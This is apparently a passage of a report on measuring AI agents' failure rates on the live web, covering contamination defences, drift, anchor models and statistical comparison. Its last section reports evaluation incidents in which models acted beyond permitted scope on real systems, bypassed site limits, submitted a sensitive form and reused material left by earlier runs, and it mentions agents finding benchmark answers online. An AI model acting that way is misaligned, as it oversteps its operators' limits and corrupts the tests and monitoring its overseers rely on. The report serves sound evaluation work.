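The simplest defence is to stop the agent from opening sites that host the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues tried this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). Their search agents had found the benchmark with its answers on the data-sharing site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. But blocking one site leaves open the forums, question banks and papers where Wang and colleagues found many of their leaks, and a longer blocklist also removes ordinary sources. Adding sites to the blocklist between rounds also changes the test.

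Withholding the test items works better, because a model can't find unpublished items online. But outsiders then can't repeat the test or check whether its items are fair. The items also don't stay entirely secret, because the agent sends parts of each one to a search provider as queries, and published transcripts reveal the rest. The Princeton leaderboard therefore encrypts its run records to keep the tasks out of search results, but it also gives instructions for decrypting them, so a determined reader can still see the tasks. Testers can compromise by publishing a few sample items and the rules for writing them.

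A marker string is a unique run of characters that testers put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any file that contains it, and a scaffold can discard retrieved pages that contain it. Neither method catches a question copied without the marker, which is usually how questions appear in papers and forum posts. BrowseComp's marker is also the password for decrypting its questions and answers, so it gave no protection against a model that found the files and the decryption code.

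None of these measures catches everything, so testers also need to look for leaks afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend that providers release the agent's search queries, the pages it visited and the evidence it used. Testers can use these records to report the failure rate with and without the contaminated runs. Wang and colleagues also recommend testing in a closed collection of documents, which solves the problem but means the agent is no longer tested on the live web.

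### Newly written questions

Another defence is to write questions about very recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is a capability benchmark of 335 questions, each depending on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from six databases of dated events, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. Filters remove widely reported events, which models may learn quickly, and facts that may change, such as a film's total earnings.

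Annotators then combined a recent fact with older clues in each question. Other people confirmed that the answer was correct and, as far as they could tell, unique. They also looked for older pages that would make the recent fact unnecessary. Finally, three people tried to solve the question, and it was discarded if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

Without search, every model tested answered fewer than 2% of the new questions. On BrowseComp, one model had answered 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts without search. With search, the models scored far lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed.

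| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | −28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | −34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | −32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | −13.8 |

People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones in similar times. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that models had been using the web largely to confirm what they already knew, and that their scores fell once they had to discover something. The near-zero scores without search support this conclusion. However, all the models used the same search service, and obscure recent events may also be harder for it to find.

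New questions lose this advantage with time. The benchmark is public, so its questions can enter training data or turn up in a search, and the facts they ask about will no longer be new to the next generation of models. The maintainers preserve archived copies, which let others repeat an old round but don't make its questions new again. Writing another round is expensive because it is mostly done by hand. The filters also make the method less suitable for safety evaluations, since the false claims that matter most to users are often widely shared and change as they spread. A safety team could keep the 90-day rule and the check for older pages but would have to drop the preference for obscure events.

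### Replacing an expired item

Everyone who maintains a live test eventually has to decide what to do with expired items, and each choice changes what the score means. Dropping items can have a large effect. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) removed 107 blocked or outdated tasks from WebVoyager, and the success rate of one unchanged agent rose from 60.3% to 69.2%. When they removed 20 of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, the agent's success rate rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. They therefore warn against comparing these scores with results on the full sets.

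Replacing items keeps the test at its full size but raises a harder problem. In the invented 400-item test, 80 items led to an offending page in March, and model A failed 48 items. By September, the offending pages for 40 of those items were gone. Model A had not changed, but its score now depended on what the testers did with the 40 items.

| What the testers do with the 40 items | Failures | Failure rate |
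|---|---|---|
| Keep them as they are | 29 of 400 | 7.25% |
| Retire them | 28 of 360 | 7.8% |
| Replace them with items whose pages deceive model A half the time | 48 of 400 | 12% |
| Replace them with items whose pages deceive it 70% of the time | 56 of 400 | 14% |

Testers who keep the items correctly measure how often model A now fails when users ask these 400 things. Testers who replace the items, restoring the share of offending pages to 20%, learn how model A handles current deceptions. But the 12% figure then no longer describes how often users meet a deception, because the testers chose the share of offending pages themselves.

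Testers should therefore decide before the first round what defines an item. If it is a question that users ask, the item expires only when people stop asking it or it no longer makes sense, so testers should count the disappearance of an offending page as a result and keep the item. If it is a threat, such as a page with a planted instruction, the item expires when the threat disappears, and testers have to replace the item. Tests based on users' questions also need new questions as users' interests change, or they will gradually become outdated.

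Finding an equivalent replacement is difficult. Online-Mind2Web's maintainers look for a task on the same website that takes a person a similar number of steps. Steps are a reasonable measure of effort, but two pages of the same length can differ greatly in how well they deceive a model. *LiveBrowseComp* shows that human difficulty can be misleading, since its questions were about as hard for people as BrowseComp's, but models scored 14 to 36 points lower on them. Something similar could happen with false claims. A model may have learned in training that last year's claims are false, so if testers replace them with new ones, the same model may fail more often even though people find the new claims no more convincing.

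Akkil and colleagues propose that when a task becomes impossible, the test's maintainers should remove it and recalculate all earlier scores. Old and new scores then cover the same tasks, and recalculating takes little work if earlier testers published their verdicts for each task. But this can't continue indefinitely. If 12% of the tasks expire each year, only about 53% remain after five years (0.88⁵), and those will tend to concern stable websites and long-lived pages. Recalculating also can't show how an old model would have done on a new task.

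To tell a change in the test from a change in the model, testers have to run the old and new items side by side while both still work. Suppose that in September they run model B on the 360 surviving items and on a revised set of 400, and it fails 10% of the surviving items and 13% of the revised set. Because the model is the same, the three-point difference comes from the new items and chance. Testers can then publish one series of scores for the surviving items and another for the current set, with a version date on each. They should run both sets at every changeover, because the provider may have withdrawn the old model by the time anyone asks why the score changed.

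## Separating changes in the web from changes in the model

Running old and new items side by side shows how much of a change in the score comes from the items. It doesn't separate the effect of changes in the web from the effect of changes in the model, because model A ran in March and model B in September. Statistical analysis can separate them only if the testers also collected the right runs.

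### The parts of a score

Give a run the value 1 if the model failed and 0 if it did not, so that the average over all runs is the failure rate. Testers can then write the value as a sum:

value of one run = overall average + model + date + item + (model × date) + chance

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model | how much more or less often this model fails than the average model |
| Date | how much more or less often all models fail on this date, whether because of pages, search ranking, the network or the judge |
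| Item | how much more or less often models fail this item than the average item |
| Model × date | how much more strongly this model reacts to the date than other models do |
| Chance | what still varies when the same model attempts the same item again on the same date |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses the shortest version of this sum, an average for each item plus random variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) adds terms for the model, the scaffold, the benchmark and combinations of them, and applies the method to 22 agent benchmarks. A live-web test also needs a term for the date.

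The sum has no term for a page change that affects only one item, so the calculation treats that change as chance. A plain sum can also predict a failure rate below 0%. Hardy and colleagues avoid this by adding the effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities.

### One difference with several possible causes

In the invented test, model A failed 12% of the 400 items in March and model B failed 19% in September. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the overall average and the item effects, since the items were the same. This leaves:

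7 points = (model B − model A) + (September − March) + difference between the model × date terms + chance

Even without the last two terms, many combinations of model and web changes could produce the same 7-point increase in the failure rate. Model B may fail 7 points more often on an unchanged web. The models may be equally safe, with changes in the web raising the failure rate by 7 points. Or model B may fail 3 points less often, while changes in the web raise the failure rate by 10 points.

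Testing more items would measure the 7-point difference more precisely, but the model's share of it would remain just as uncertain. With 400 items per model, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 12 points. With 40,000 items and the same failure rates, it would run from 6.5 to 7.5. Hardy and colleagues found the same limit for scaffolds. Most of the benchmarks they studied closely had results from only two or three scaffolds, and even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

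Medical researchers have this problem in platform trials, in which new treatments join while the trial is running. Including control patients who enrolled before a treatment joined can make the comparison more precise, but it can also bias the comparison if conditions drifted between their enrollment and the treatment's arrival (Krotka, Posch and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*). *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, König and colleagues, 2022) describes how to correct the earlier controls for this drift by using data from all treatment groups to estimate the trend over time.

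### Subtracting the anchor's change

An anchor model serves the same purpose in a live-web test. Testers rerun this unchanging model at every date, so changes in its score show the effect of drift. Suppose the testers ran one on the same 400 items in both months.

| | March | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, then model B | 12% (48 failures) | 19% (76 failures) | +7 |
| Anchor model | 10% (40 failures) | 15% (60 failures) | +5 |
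| Gap to the anchor | 2 points | 4 points | +2 |

The anchor did not change, so its 5-point rise estimates the drift. Subtracting that from the raw rise leaves 2 points for the change of model. Statisticians call this a difference in differences.

The uncertainty comes from the standard error, which measures how far a result typically lands from the value that endless repetition would give. The squared standard error of a failure rate *p* from *n* independent items is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the four samples this gives:

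- model A in March: 0.12 × 0.88 / 400 = 0.000264
- model B in September: 0.19 × 0.81 / 400 = 0.000385
- anchor in March: 0.10 × 0.90 / 400 = 0.000225
- anchor in September: 0.15 × 0.85 / 400 = 0.000319

The first two variances add up to 0.000649, so the standard error is √0.000649 = 0.0255, or 2.55 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the raw rise is 7 ± 5 points. All four variances add up to 0.001193, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points and an interval of 2 ± 7 points, or about −5 to 9.

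In the raw comparison, model B seemed less safe than model A. After the correction, it could be anywhere from 5 points safer to 9 points less safe. The interval is wider because the measurement of the anchor's change has its own error. With these four samples, testers would have only an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10 points.

### Pairing the results by item

The calculation above treats the four samples as independent, although all of them used the same items. An item that leads one model to a scam page often leads another there too. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference for each item first and then the standard error of those differences:

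standard error of a paired difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

The standard error shrinks as the overlap grows between the items that are hard in each of the two sets of results. If every pair among the four samples has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference in differences falls from 3.5 to 2.4 points, and the interval narrows to about −3 to 7. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval is about −4 to 8.

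A model's results on the live web can lose much of their correlation within days. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a capability, finding current financial figures on the web. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 of the same 85 questions correctly on both 14 and 16 September 2026, but 11 answers had gone from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. Pairing the results by question gives the change in accuracy a standard error of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 if the two days were independent. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4, which is low partly because many of the correct figures had also changed. Results from two different models tested six months apart may well be less correlated.

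### Choosing and checking an anchor

Search-engine researchers have used anchors for years under the name "pivot systems". In *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (2024), Keller, Breuer and Schaer run a search system and a pivot on an early and a later version of a document collection. They calculate the system's improvement over the pivot on each version and subtract one from the other. LongEval, a recurring contest for search systems, uses the same measure with the word-matching method BM25 as its pivot. A result of 0 means that a system changed as the pivot did, according to *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026).

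Keller and colleagues divide the improvement by the pivot's score, which assumes that drift multiplies scores instead of adding to them. The choice matters in the invented test, where the anchor's failure rate grew by half. If model A's rate had also grown by half, it would have reached 18%, leaving 1 point to attribute to model B instead of 2. On the log-odds scale, model A would have reached 17.8%. Testers can't tell from the data which scale is right, so they should name one before they see the results.

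Testers can keep BM25 unchanged because it is a short program, but they can't do this with a hosted language model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) ran the same shopping experiments in early August and late September 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made very similar choices both times, but Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a significantly stronger preference for products in the top row the second time. If testers used a model that changed like this as their anchor, they would mistake its change for a change in the web. A model whose weights they store themselves is a safer anchor. They can also check any anchor by rerunning it on a frozen collection at each date, where its failure rate should stay the same apart from chance.

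An anchor must also be able to detect changes in the web. If it never fails in March, it can't show that the web has become safer by September. In search research, *Addressing Different Evaluation Environments for Information Retrieval through Pivot Systems* found that agreement with the official ranking of systems varied greatly with the measure and with which system served as the pivot, or anchor.

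### When drift affects the models differently

Difference in differences assumes that model A's failure rate would also have risen by 5 points if the testers had run it again in September. In terms of the sum, the model × date effects must be equal. The assumption may be false if the anchor searches less than the models it stands in for.

Suppose 1% of the pages that models open are offending in March and 2% in September. The anchor opens three pages per item, and model A opens twelve. Each fails half of the items in which it opens at least one offending page and none of the others.

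| | Anchor (3 pages) | Model A (12 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Items with an offending page, March | 3.0% | 11.4% |
| Items with an offending page, September | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Rise in failure rate | 1.5 points | 5.1 points |

Suppose model B is model A under a new name. Its failure rate in September is 5.1 points higher than model A's was in March, but the anchor accounts for only 1.5 of those points. The remaining 3.6 look like a loss of safety, even though the model has not changed.

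Models can react unequally when test conditions change. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on the same safety questions, both directly and through three scaffolds, without web access. One scaffold, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, made Claude Opus 4.6 do 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 do 18.8 points better on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Neither model would have been a useful anchor for predicting the other's change.

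There is less evidence on dates. In Wang and colleagues' LiveSearch, three models' totals changed by 0, −3 and −2 questions out of 85 over two days. These changes are consistent with equal drift, but there is too little data to confirm it. On the 29 questions with the same correct answer on both days, the three models together lost 14 right answers and gained none. This suggests a shared cause, such as the search tool or the judge, although some of the 14 losses may involve the same questions.

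Testers can check the assumption with a second anchor that searches about as much as models A and B. If its failure rate rises from 11% to 18%, the corrected difference is 0 points instead of 2, and the testers should report both. Using several anchors also reduces the standard error. In the invented test, five anchors would lower it from 3.5 to about 2.8 points if all samples are treated as independent, but it could not fall below 2.55, the error of the raw comparison, however many anchors they used. Testers can also use transcripts to count how many pages each model opened and how many of those were offending pages.

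### Removing the judge from the date effect

The date term also includes any change in the judge. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of an AI agent that conducts job interviews, warns that a firm comparing raw scores over time can conclude that the agent got worse when in fact the reviewer changed. The simplest remedy is to store all transcripts and judge those from March and September together, in random order, with one version of the judge. This works if the judge needs only the transcript, but not if it looks up the cited pages again.

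When testers must score transcripts as they go, they can regularly have the current judge rescore a fixed set that humans have already labelled. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to monitor written answers from deployed products. The items and the human labels never change, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the labels can come only from the judge. When Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method identified the change in all 60 trials and never attributed it to the product. When the change was a stricter prompt for the judge, the method was right in 110 of 120 trials. The method can miss a change that affects only how the judge scores a new model's style, because the old transcripts don't contain that style.

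Li also shows that testing for drift repeatedly can make false alarms much more likely. A standard test with a 5% error rate, repeated at every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. At the same error rate, a team that runs one independent test a month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

Li's alternative keeps a running measure of the evidence that the judge has changed. Each new score on the fixed set raises or lowers this measure, which triggers an alarm only if it passes a high threshold. If the judge has not changed, the chance of ever triggering an alarm stays below a limit set in advance, however often someone checks.

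### Running both models in the same hours

Most of these corrections become unnecessary if model A still exists in September. The testers can then run it again alongside model B:

1. For each item, choose at random which model goes first, because a site may block or treat differently a second visit from the same address.
2. Run both models within the same hour, with the same scaffold settings, location and fresh browser data.
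3. Repeat the pair on other days, with a new random order each time.
4. Judge all the transcripts together without telling the judge which model produced them.

Both models are now tested on the September web, so the date effect cancels. Hardy and colleagues state the general rule that effects of the conditions cancel only when the models share those conditions. The model × date term doesn't cancel, but the comparison now addresses the narrower and more useful question of which model fails more often on the current web.

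Suppose model A fails 68 of the 400 items in September and model B fails 76, as before. Both fail 36 of them, only model A fails another 32, and only model B fails another 40. Model B's failure rate is again 2 points higher, but the standard error depends only on the 72 items where the models differ:

standard error = √(72 − 8²/400) / 400 = 0.021, or 2.1 points

The interval is about −2 to 6 percentage points, narrower than the −5 to 9 obtained with the anchor, and it doesn't assume equal drift. The September round needs the same number of runs, because model A's 400 runs replace the anchor's. Rerunning model A also measures the drift directly, as a rise in its failure rate from 12% to 17%.

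In this example, most of the apparent loss of safety came from changes in the web, and it is still unclear whether model B is less safe. By Miller's sample-size formula, if the models disagreed as often as they did here, the testers would need about 3,500 items for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, or about 560 items for a difference of 5 points.

### How many runs per item

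All the figures so far use one run per item. For agents, a single run can be misleading even when the environment doesn't change. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the capability benchmark SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Scores on a single task can vary far more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a capability benchmark of office work, reports that a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense claim task and 0.10 in another.

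A small p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal) doesn't make up for a lack of repeated runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a test on one run of each system describes only those two runs. In one of its comparisons, one configuration led another by 0.054, and a single task had contributed an advantage of 0.300.

Repeats reduce only part of the error. For *n* items with *K* runs each, Miller gives:

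squared standard error = (variance between items + average variance from chance / *K*) / *n*

If model A in March has a 50% chance of failing each of the 80 items with an offending page and a 2.5% chance of failing each of the others, the variance between items is 0.036 and the variance from chance is 0.070. Chance therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total variance.

| Runs per item | Standard error for similar items | Standard error for these 400 items only |
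|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 1.0 points | 0.3 points |

The middle column applies if the 400 items stand for all similar questions that users might ask, and the last column applies if only these 400 matter. In the first case, going from 5 runs to 20 barely helps, and the money is better spent on new items. Extra runs help more when comparing models, because pairing already removes much of the variation between items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable. Either pairing or repeated runs lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

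Repeated runs also show whether a model fails the same items each time, which can't be determined from the overall failure rate. NIST compared two sets of reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On one set, the models more often got the same question right in one run and wrong in another. In a safety evaluation, if a model always fails the same 12% of items, the safety team can look for what those items have in common. If it instead fails every item in 12% of runs, any user may encounter the failure by asking again.

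Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation between repeated runs of the same item into larger differences between items, which more repeats can't average out.

### Resampling items, then runs

When a test combines several models, dates and repeats, a formula for the standard error becomes unwieldy. Resampling, also known as the bootstrap, estimates it from the data instead. For a test with five runs per model and item, it works like this:

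1. Draw 400 items at random from the 400, putting each back before the next draw. Some items appear twice or more, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. For each drawn item, draw five of model A's five runs in the same way, and five of model B's.
3. Calculate the difference between the failure rates.
4. Repeat all this a few thousand times (Gringras used 2,000 rounds), and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

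Testers draw items first because five runs of one item carry less information than one run each of five items. If they pooled the 2,000 runs for model A in the example above, they would get a standard error of 0.7 points instead of the correct 1.1. Drawing both models' runs for the same item keeps the results paired.

Step 2 makes the interval slightly too wide, because the item averages already vary by chance. With five runs per item, the standard error for model A would be about 1.2. Testers who want a tighter interval can skip step 2 and keep all five runs of every drawn item. Testers who care only about these 400 items should instead skip step 1 and resample only the runs.

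Items can also depend on one another. If 20 of them lead to the same scam site, removing the site changes all 20, so testers should draw them as a group. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error.

Resampling the runs cannot show how the score would differ on another date, because all the runs come from dates already tested. If drift typically moves the failure rate by 2 points from one month to the next, an estimate of the year's average from a single month will typically be off by at least 2 points, however many items the test includes. Testing in four months spread over the year would halve that error if the months' deviations from the average were independent.

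With enough dates, a mixed model can estimate the size of the date effect by treating each date as a random deviation from a long-run average. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the same use in weapons testing, where a system performs differently from day to day and the results have to apply beyond the few days of the trial. Two dates are too few, because a single difference gives almost no information about how much dates vary in general.

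### Expired items as missing data

An item's result is missing if a site closes and the item can no longer run, but not if the item still runs after its offending page has gone. Suppose 40 of the 400 items are lost and a model fails 40 of the other 360. The usual report would be a failure rate of 40 of 360, or 11.1%, which assumes that the model would have failed the lost items at the same rate.

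Without that assumption, the model's failure rate on the full set could be anywhere from 10% (40 of 400), if it would have passed all 40 lost items, to 20% (80 of 400), if it would have failed them all. These bounds hold regardless of why the items disappeared. Adding the error from the choice of items widens the range to about 7% to 24%.

The upper bound is an extreme case, but the true failure rate may well be above 11.1%. Hosting companies take down scam sites sooner than they do public libraries' pages, so the lost items were probably riskier than average. Earlier results can narrow the range. If the model failed 12 of the 40 lost items in March, a reasonable estimate for the full set is 52 of 400, or 13%.

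Lost items add more uncertainty to a comparison between models than to a single model's failure rate. If model B fails 8 more of the 360 surviving items than model A, the difference on the full set could be anywhere from −8 to 12 percentage points, because all 40 lost items might have gone against either model. Testers can avoid this wide range by limiting the claim to the surviving items, provided that the same items are missing for both models. Wang and colleagues' LiveSearch similarly compares dates using only questions available on both. About 110 of its 153 questions have an answer on a given day, and the others stay in the pool in case their data return. This approach fails if a site blocks one model's scaffold but not the other's, because the missing results then depend on the model.

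### Failures too rare to appear

Some failures matter even if they happen once in a thousand runs, and a test may record none of them even though the rate isn't zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. For any large number of runs *n* with no failures, the limit is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes how medical reviewers use this "rule of three" for side effects that a trial did not observe. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

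The 1% limit holds only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 5 attempts at each of 60 items, and the model treats an item the same way every time, the test effectively has 60 runs and the limit is 5%. The limit on failures after reaching an offending page is also 5% if only 60 of the 300 runs reached one. The guidance on side effects also calls for an account of how thorough the detection methods were. If the judge detects only 80% of failures, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%.

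Rare failures are even harder to compare. Suppose model A fails in none of 300 runs and model B fails in three of 300. If both models were equally likely to fail, all three failures would still come from the same model one time in four. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and few can do that many on the live web. Even then, the result applies only to the web as it was during those runs.

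### Linking successive versions of a test

Maintainers can use anchor models to compare results across dates, but to compare results across versions of a test, they need items that appear in both versions. Model B failed 13% of the revised set of 400 items in September. Suppose that 360 of those items survive from the old set, that the other 40 are replacements, and that model B failed 10% of the surviving items. It then failed 36 surviving items and 16 replacements, or 40% of the replacements. The revised set is 3 points harder for model B than the surviving items alone, so a later model that fails 15% of the revised set would have failed about 12% of the surviving items.

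This link is based on 40 new items and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which gives an interval of roughly 1.5 to 4.5 points. If the maintainers revise the test five times and each link has the same standard error, the standard error of the whole chain grows to about 1.8 points (0.8 × √5).

Using only one model to link two versions is also weak, because new items may not be equally hard for all models, as the uneven drops in score on LiveBrowseComp showed. Maintainers should therefore run several models on both versions and check whether the score gaps agree. Shared models also connect one benchmark to another. In the data that Hardy and colleagues analysed in most detail, nine models had scores on all nine benchmarks. If two groups of results share no models or scaffolds, statistical software may still produce a comparison, but it will reflect the analyst's starting assumptions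 instead of data.

### Showing that two models are equally safe

An interval from −5 to 9 points includes zero, so the test did not detect a difference between models A and B. This does not show that model B is as safe as model A, because the interval also includes a rise of 9 points. Smaller tests produce wider intervals, so any two models will look "not significantly different" if the test is small enough.

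An equivalence test assumes that two results differ by a meaningful amount unless there is enough evidence otherwise. Before the test, the testers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test separately whether the data rule out a larger increase and a larger decrease. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely within the margin.

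Gringras registered in advance a margin of 2 points, within which scores would count as equivalent, and had 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold, which lets the model alternate between reasoning and using tools, lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The difference was statistically significant, so it was probably real, but it fell within the margin. The average covers six models and four benchmarks, so the score of any one model could have changed by more.

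The invented test falls far short of this. Even when both models run in the same hours, the 90% interval is −1.5 to 5.5 points, which extends beyond the 3-point margin. If the models were equally safe and disagreed as often as in the example, the testers would need about 1,700 items for an 80% chance of meeting that margin. Repeated runs would reduce that number.

Developers often need only the half of the test that checks whether the data rule out a rise in the failure rate above the margin, since it is not a problem if a new model is much safer than the old one. With 400 items, the September runs rule out a failure rate for model B more than about 5.5 percentage points above model A's. Whether that is good enough to release model B depends on what the failures are. The developer should set the margin before the first run.

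## What developers and independent evaluators do now

The cleanest way to compare two models is to run both on the live web during the same hours. In the second half of 2026, several of the organisations best placed to run such tests restricted the internet access they require.

### The retreat from live access

In July and August, evaluators disclosed that models under test had acted on real systems. In some cases testers had deliberately granted internet access, as in UK AISI's *Incident Report*. In others the models had access by mistake, as in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Four policy changes followed.

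| Date in 2026 | Organisation | New policy | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Anthropic | No internet by default | Cybersecurity evaluations |
| 1 October | UK AISI | Tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring | Highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations |
| 9 October | Anthropic | No live internet | All internal evaluations |
| 23 October | OpenAI | Stored web content instead of the live web | Training of its most advanced models |

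Under Anthropic's August rules, a test environment may connect only to the model, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. The rules cover Anthropic's own tests and those of outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against misuse. If an outside evaluator needs internet access for such a test, Anthropic first works out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

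UK AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. In August it decided that staff would have to justify granting internet access in these tests, which they had previously done by default. By 1 October it had tightened its controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designs them, and it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

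In October, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This decision matters most for live-web tests because it was not limited to cybersecurity. It came with Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic made the decision even though it considered these cases much less serious than the earlier incidents and their impact minimal.

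OpenAI's most advanced models now use a stored version of the web during training instead of the live internet, and OpenAI plans to keep this restriction until it has stronger security (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Some of its monitoring and testing still needs outside connections, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

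Security motivated these changes. OpenAI, for example, cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026). Tests without live access are also easier to repeat, but this is a side effect, and repeatability is not guaranteed. A model's outputs still vary in a closed environment, and a stored web helps another team only if that team can use the same copy. Kitson does not mention the date of OpenAI's stored web, how often OpenAI renews it or whether outsiders can use it.

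### Comparing scores from before and after the new rules

Besides changing the network setup, Anthropic's August rules require evaluators to state in the prompt what is in scope, confirm that each task is solvable, and run a monitor that flags any violation to a person and ends the run. Each of these requirements can lower a failure rate even if the model stays the same.

Prompt wording may have the largest effect. Anthropic now wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In the July incidents the claim was false, and Anthropic thinks this may have led Claude to question whether the systems it found were real. An explicit prohibition can be very effective. In the restarted run, Claude Opus 4.7 left a company's system alone once the operator forbade access.

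Solvable tasks should also produce fewer failures, because agents often look for unintended routes when the intended one is blocked. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the agent wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. Agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't explain all of the misconduct.

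A monitor that intervenes during a run affects how many failures testers count. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. If a monitor had ended each run at the first such action, it would have found at most 10. Testers who use a monitor should therefore report the share of runs with a violation, since the number of actions depends on how quickly the monitor intervenes.

If a new model went out of scope in 2% of runs under the new rules, compared with 21% for Mythos 5 in UK AISI's live runs in July, the new rules could account for much of the difference. Testers could measure the rules' effect by running Mythos 5 under the old and new rules in the same simulated environment.

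### What published results disclose

Developers usually publish a system card with each release, describing the model and its tests. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months and has begun to issue separate, more frequent reports on model behaviour. But Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify. The accounts in the table have different purposes, and each omits something another team would need to repeat the test.

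| Organisation | Activity on the live web | Disclosed | Not stated or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's actions on real websites in tests and internal use | Four kinds of unintended action | Names of the organisations affected and some details of each case |
| OpenAI | Operator agent on WebVoyager, a capability benchmark | Success rate | Number of tasks removed |
| Google | Web agent on WebVoyager | Success rate | Number of tasks removed |
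| UK AISI | Cybersecurity exercise | Dates, 122 runs, seven models | Search provider, stored pages, error margins, runs for each of five models |
| Irregular, as described by OpenAI | Cybersecurity exercises | Internet access was open by mistake | Dates, number of runs, model names, error margins |

Irregular is a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills for developers. The last row comes from OpenAI's account, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). The UK AISI row covers the institute's incident report, which it published with a longer technical report.

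UK AISI's run counts let readers calculate rates and see how uncertain some of those rates are. Besides the 43 runs of Mythos 5, UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times, and one of those runs (3%) involved unsanctioned actions. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. If those runs were split about equally, each model had around nine, and a model with no failures in nine runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 28%.

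Earlier runs also influenced later ones. One agent left messages and other material on a public site, and agents in later runs found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used something that another developer's model had left there, so its result depended partly on which models UK AISI had tested before it. Error margins calculated as if the runs were independent are too narrow. Repeating the test would also not recreate the same conditions, because UK AISI and the site's operator have since removed the material.

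Live tests can cause some of their own drift, even within a week, because later runs may encounter what earlier ones left behind. Testers can reduce this by giving each run new accounts and checking afterwards for anything the agent left. They should also randomise the order of the models, so that the same model doesn't always encounter what another has left.

In September, Anthropic released the transcript of one of its incidents so that others could build on its analysis. Anyone can now reassess the model's conduct in that run, but a single transcript does not show how often such conduct occurs.

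### Official and shared guidance

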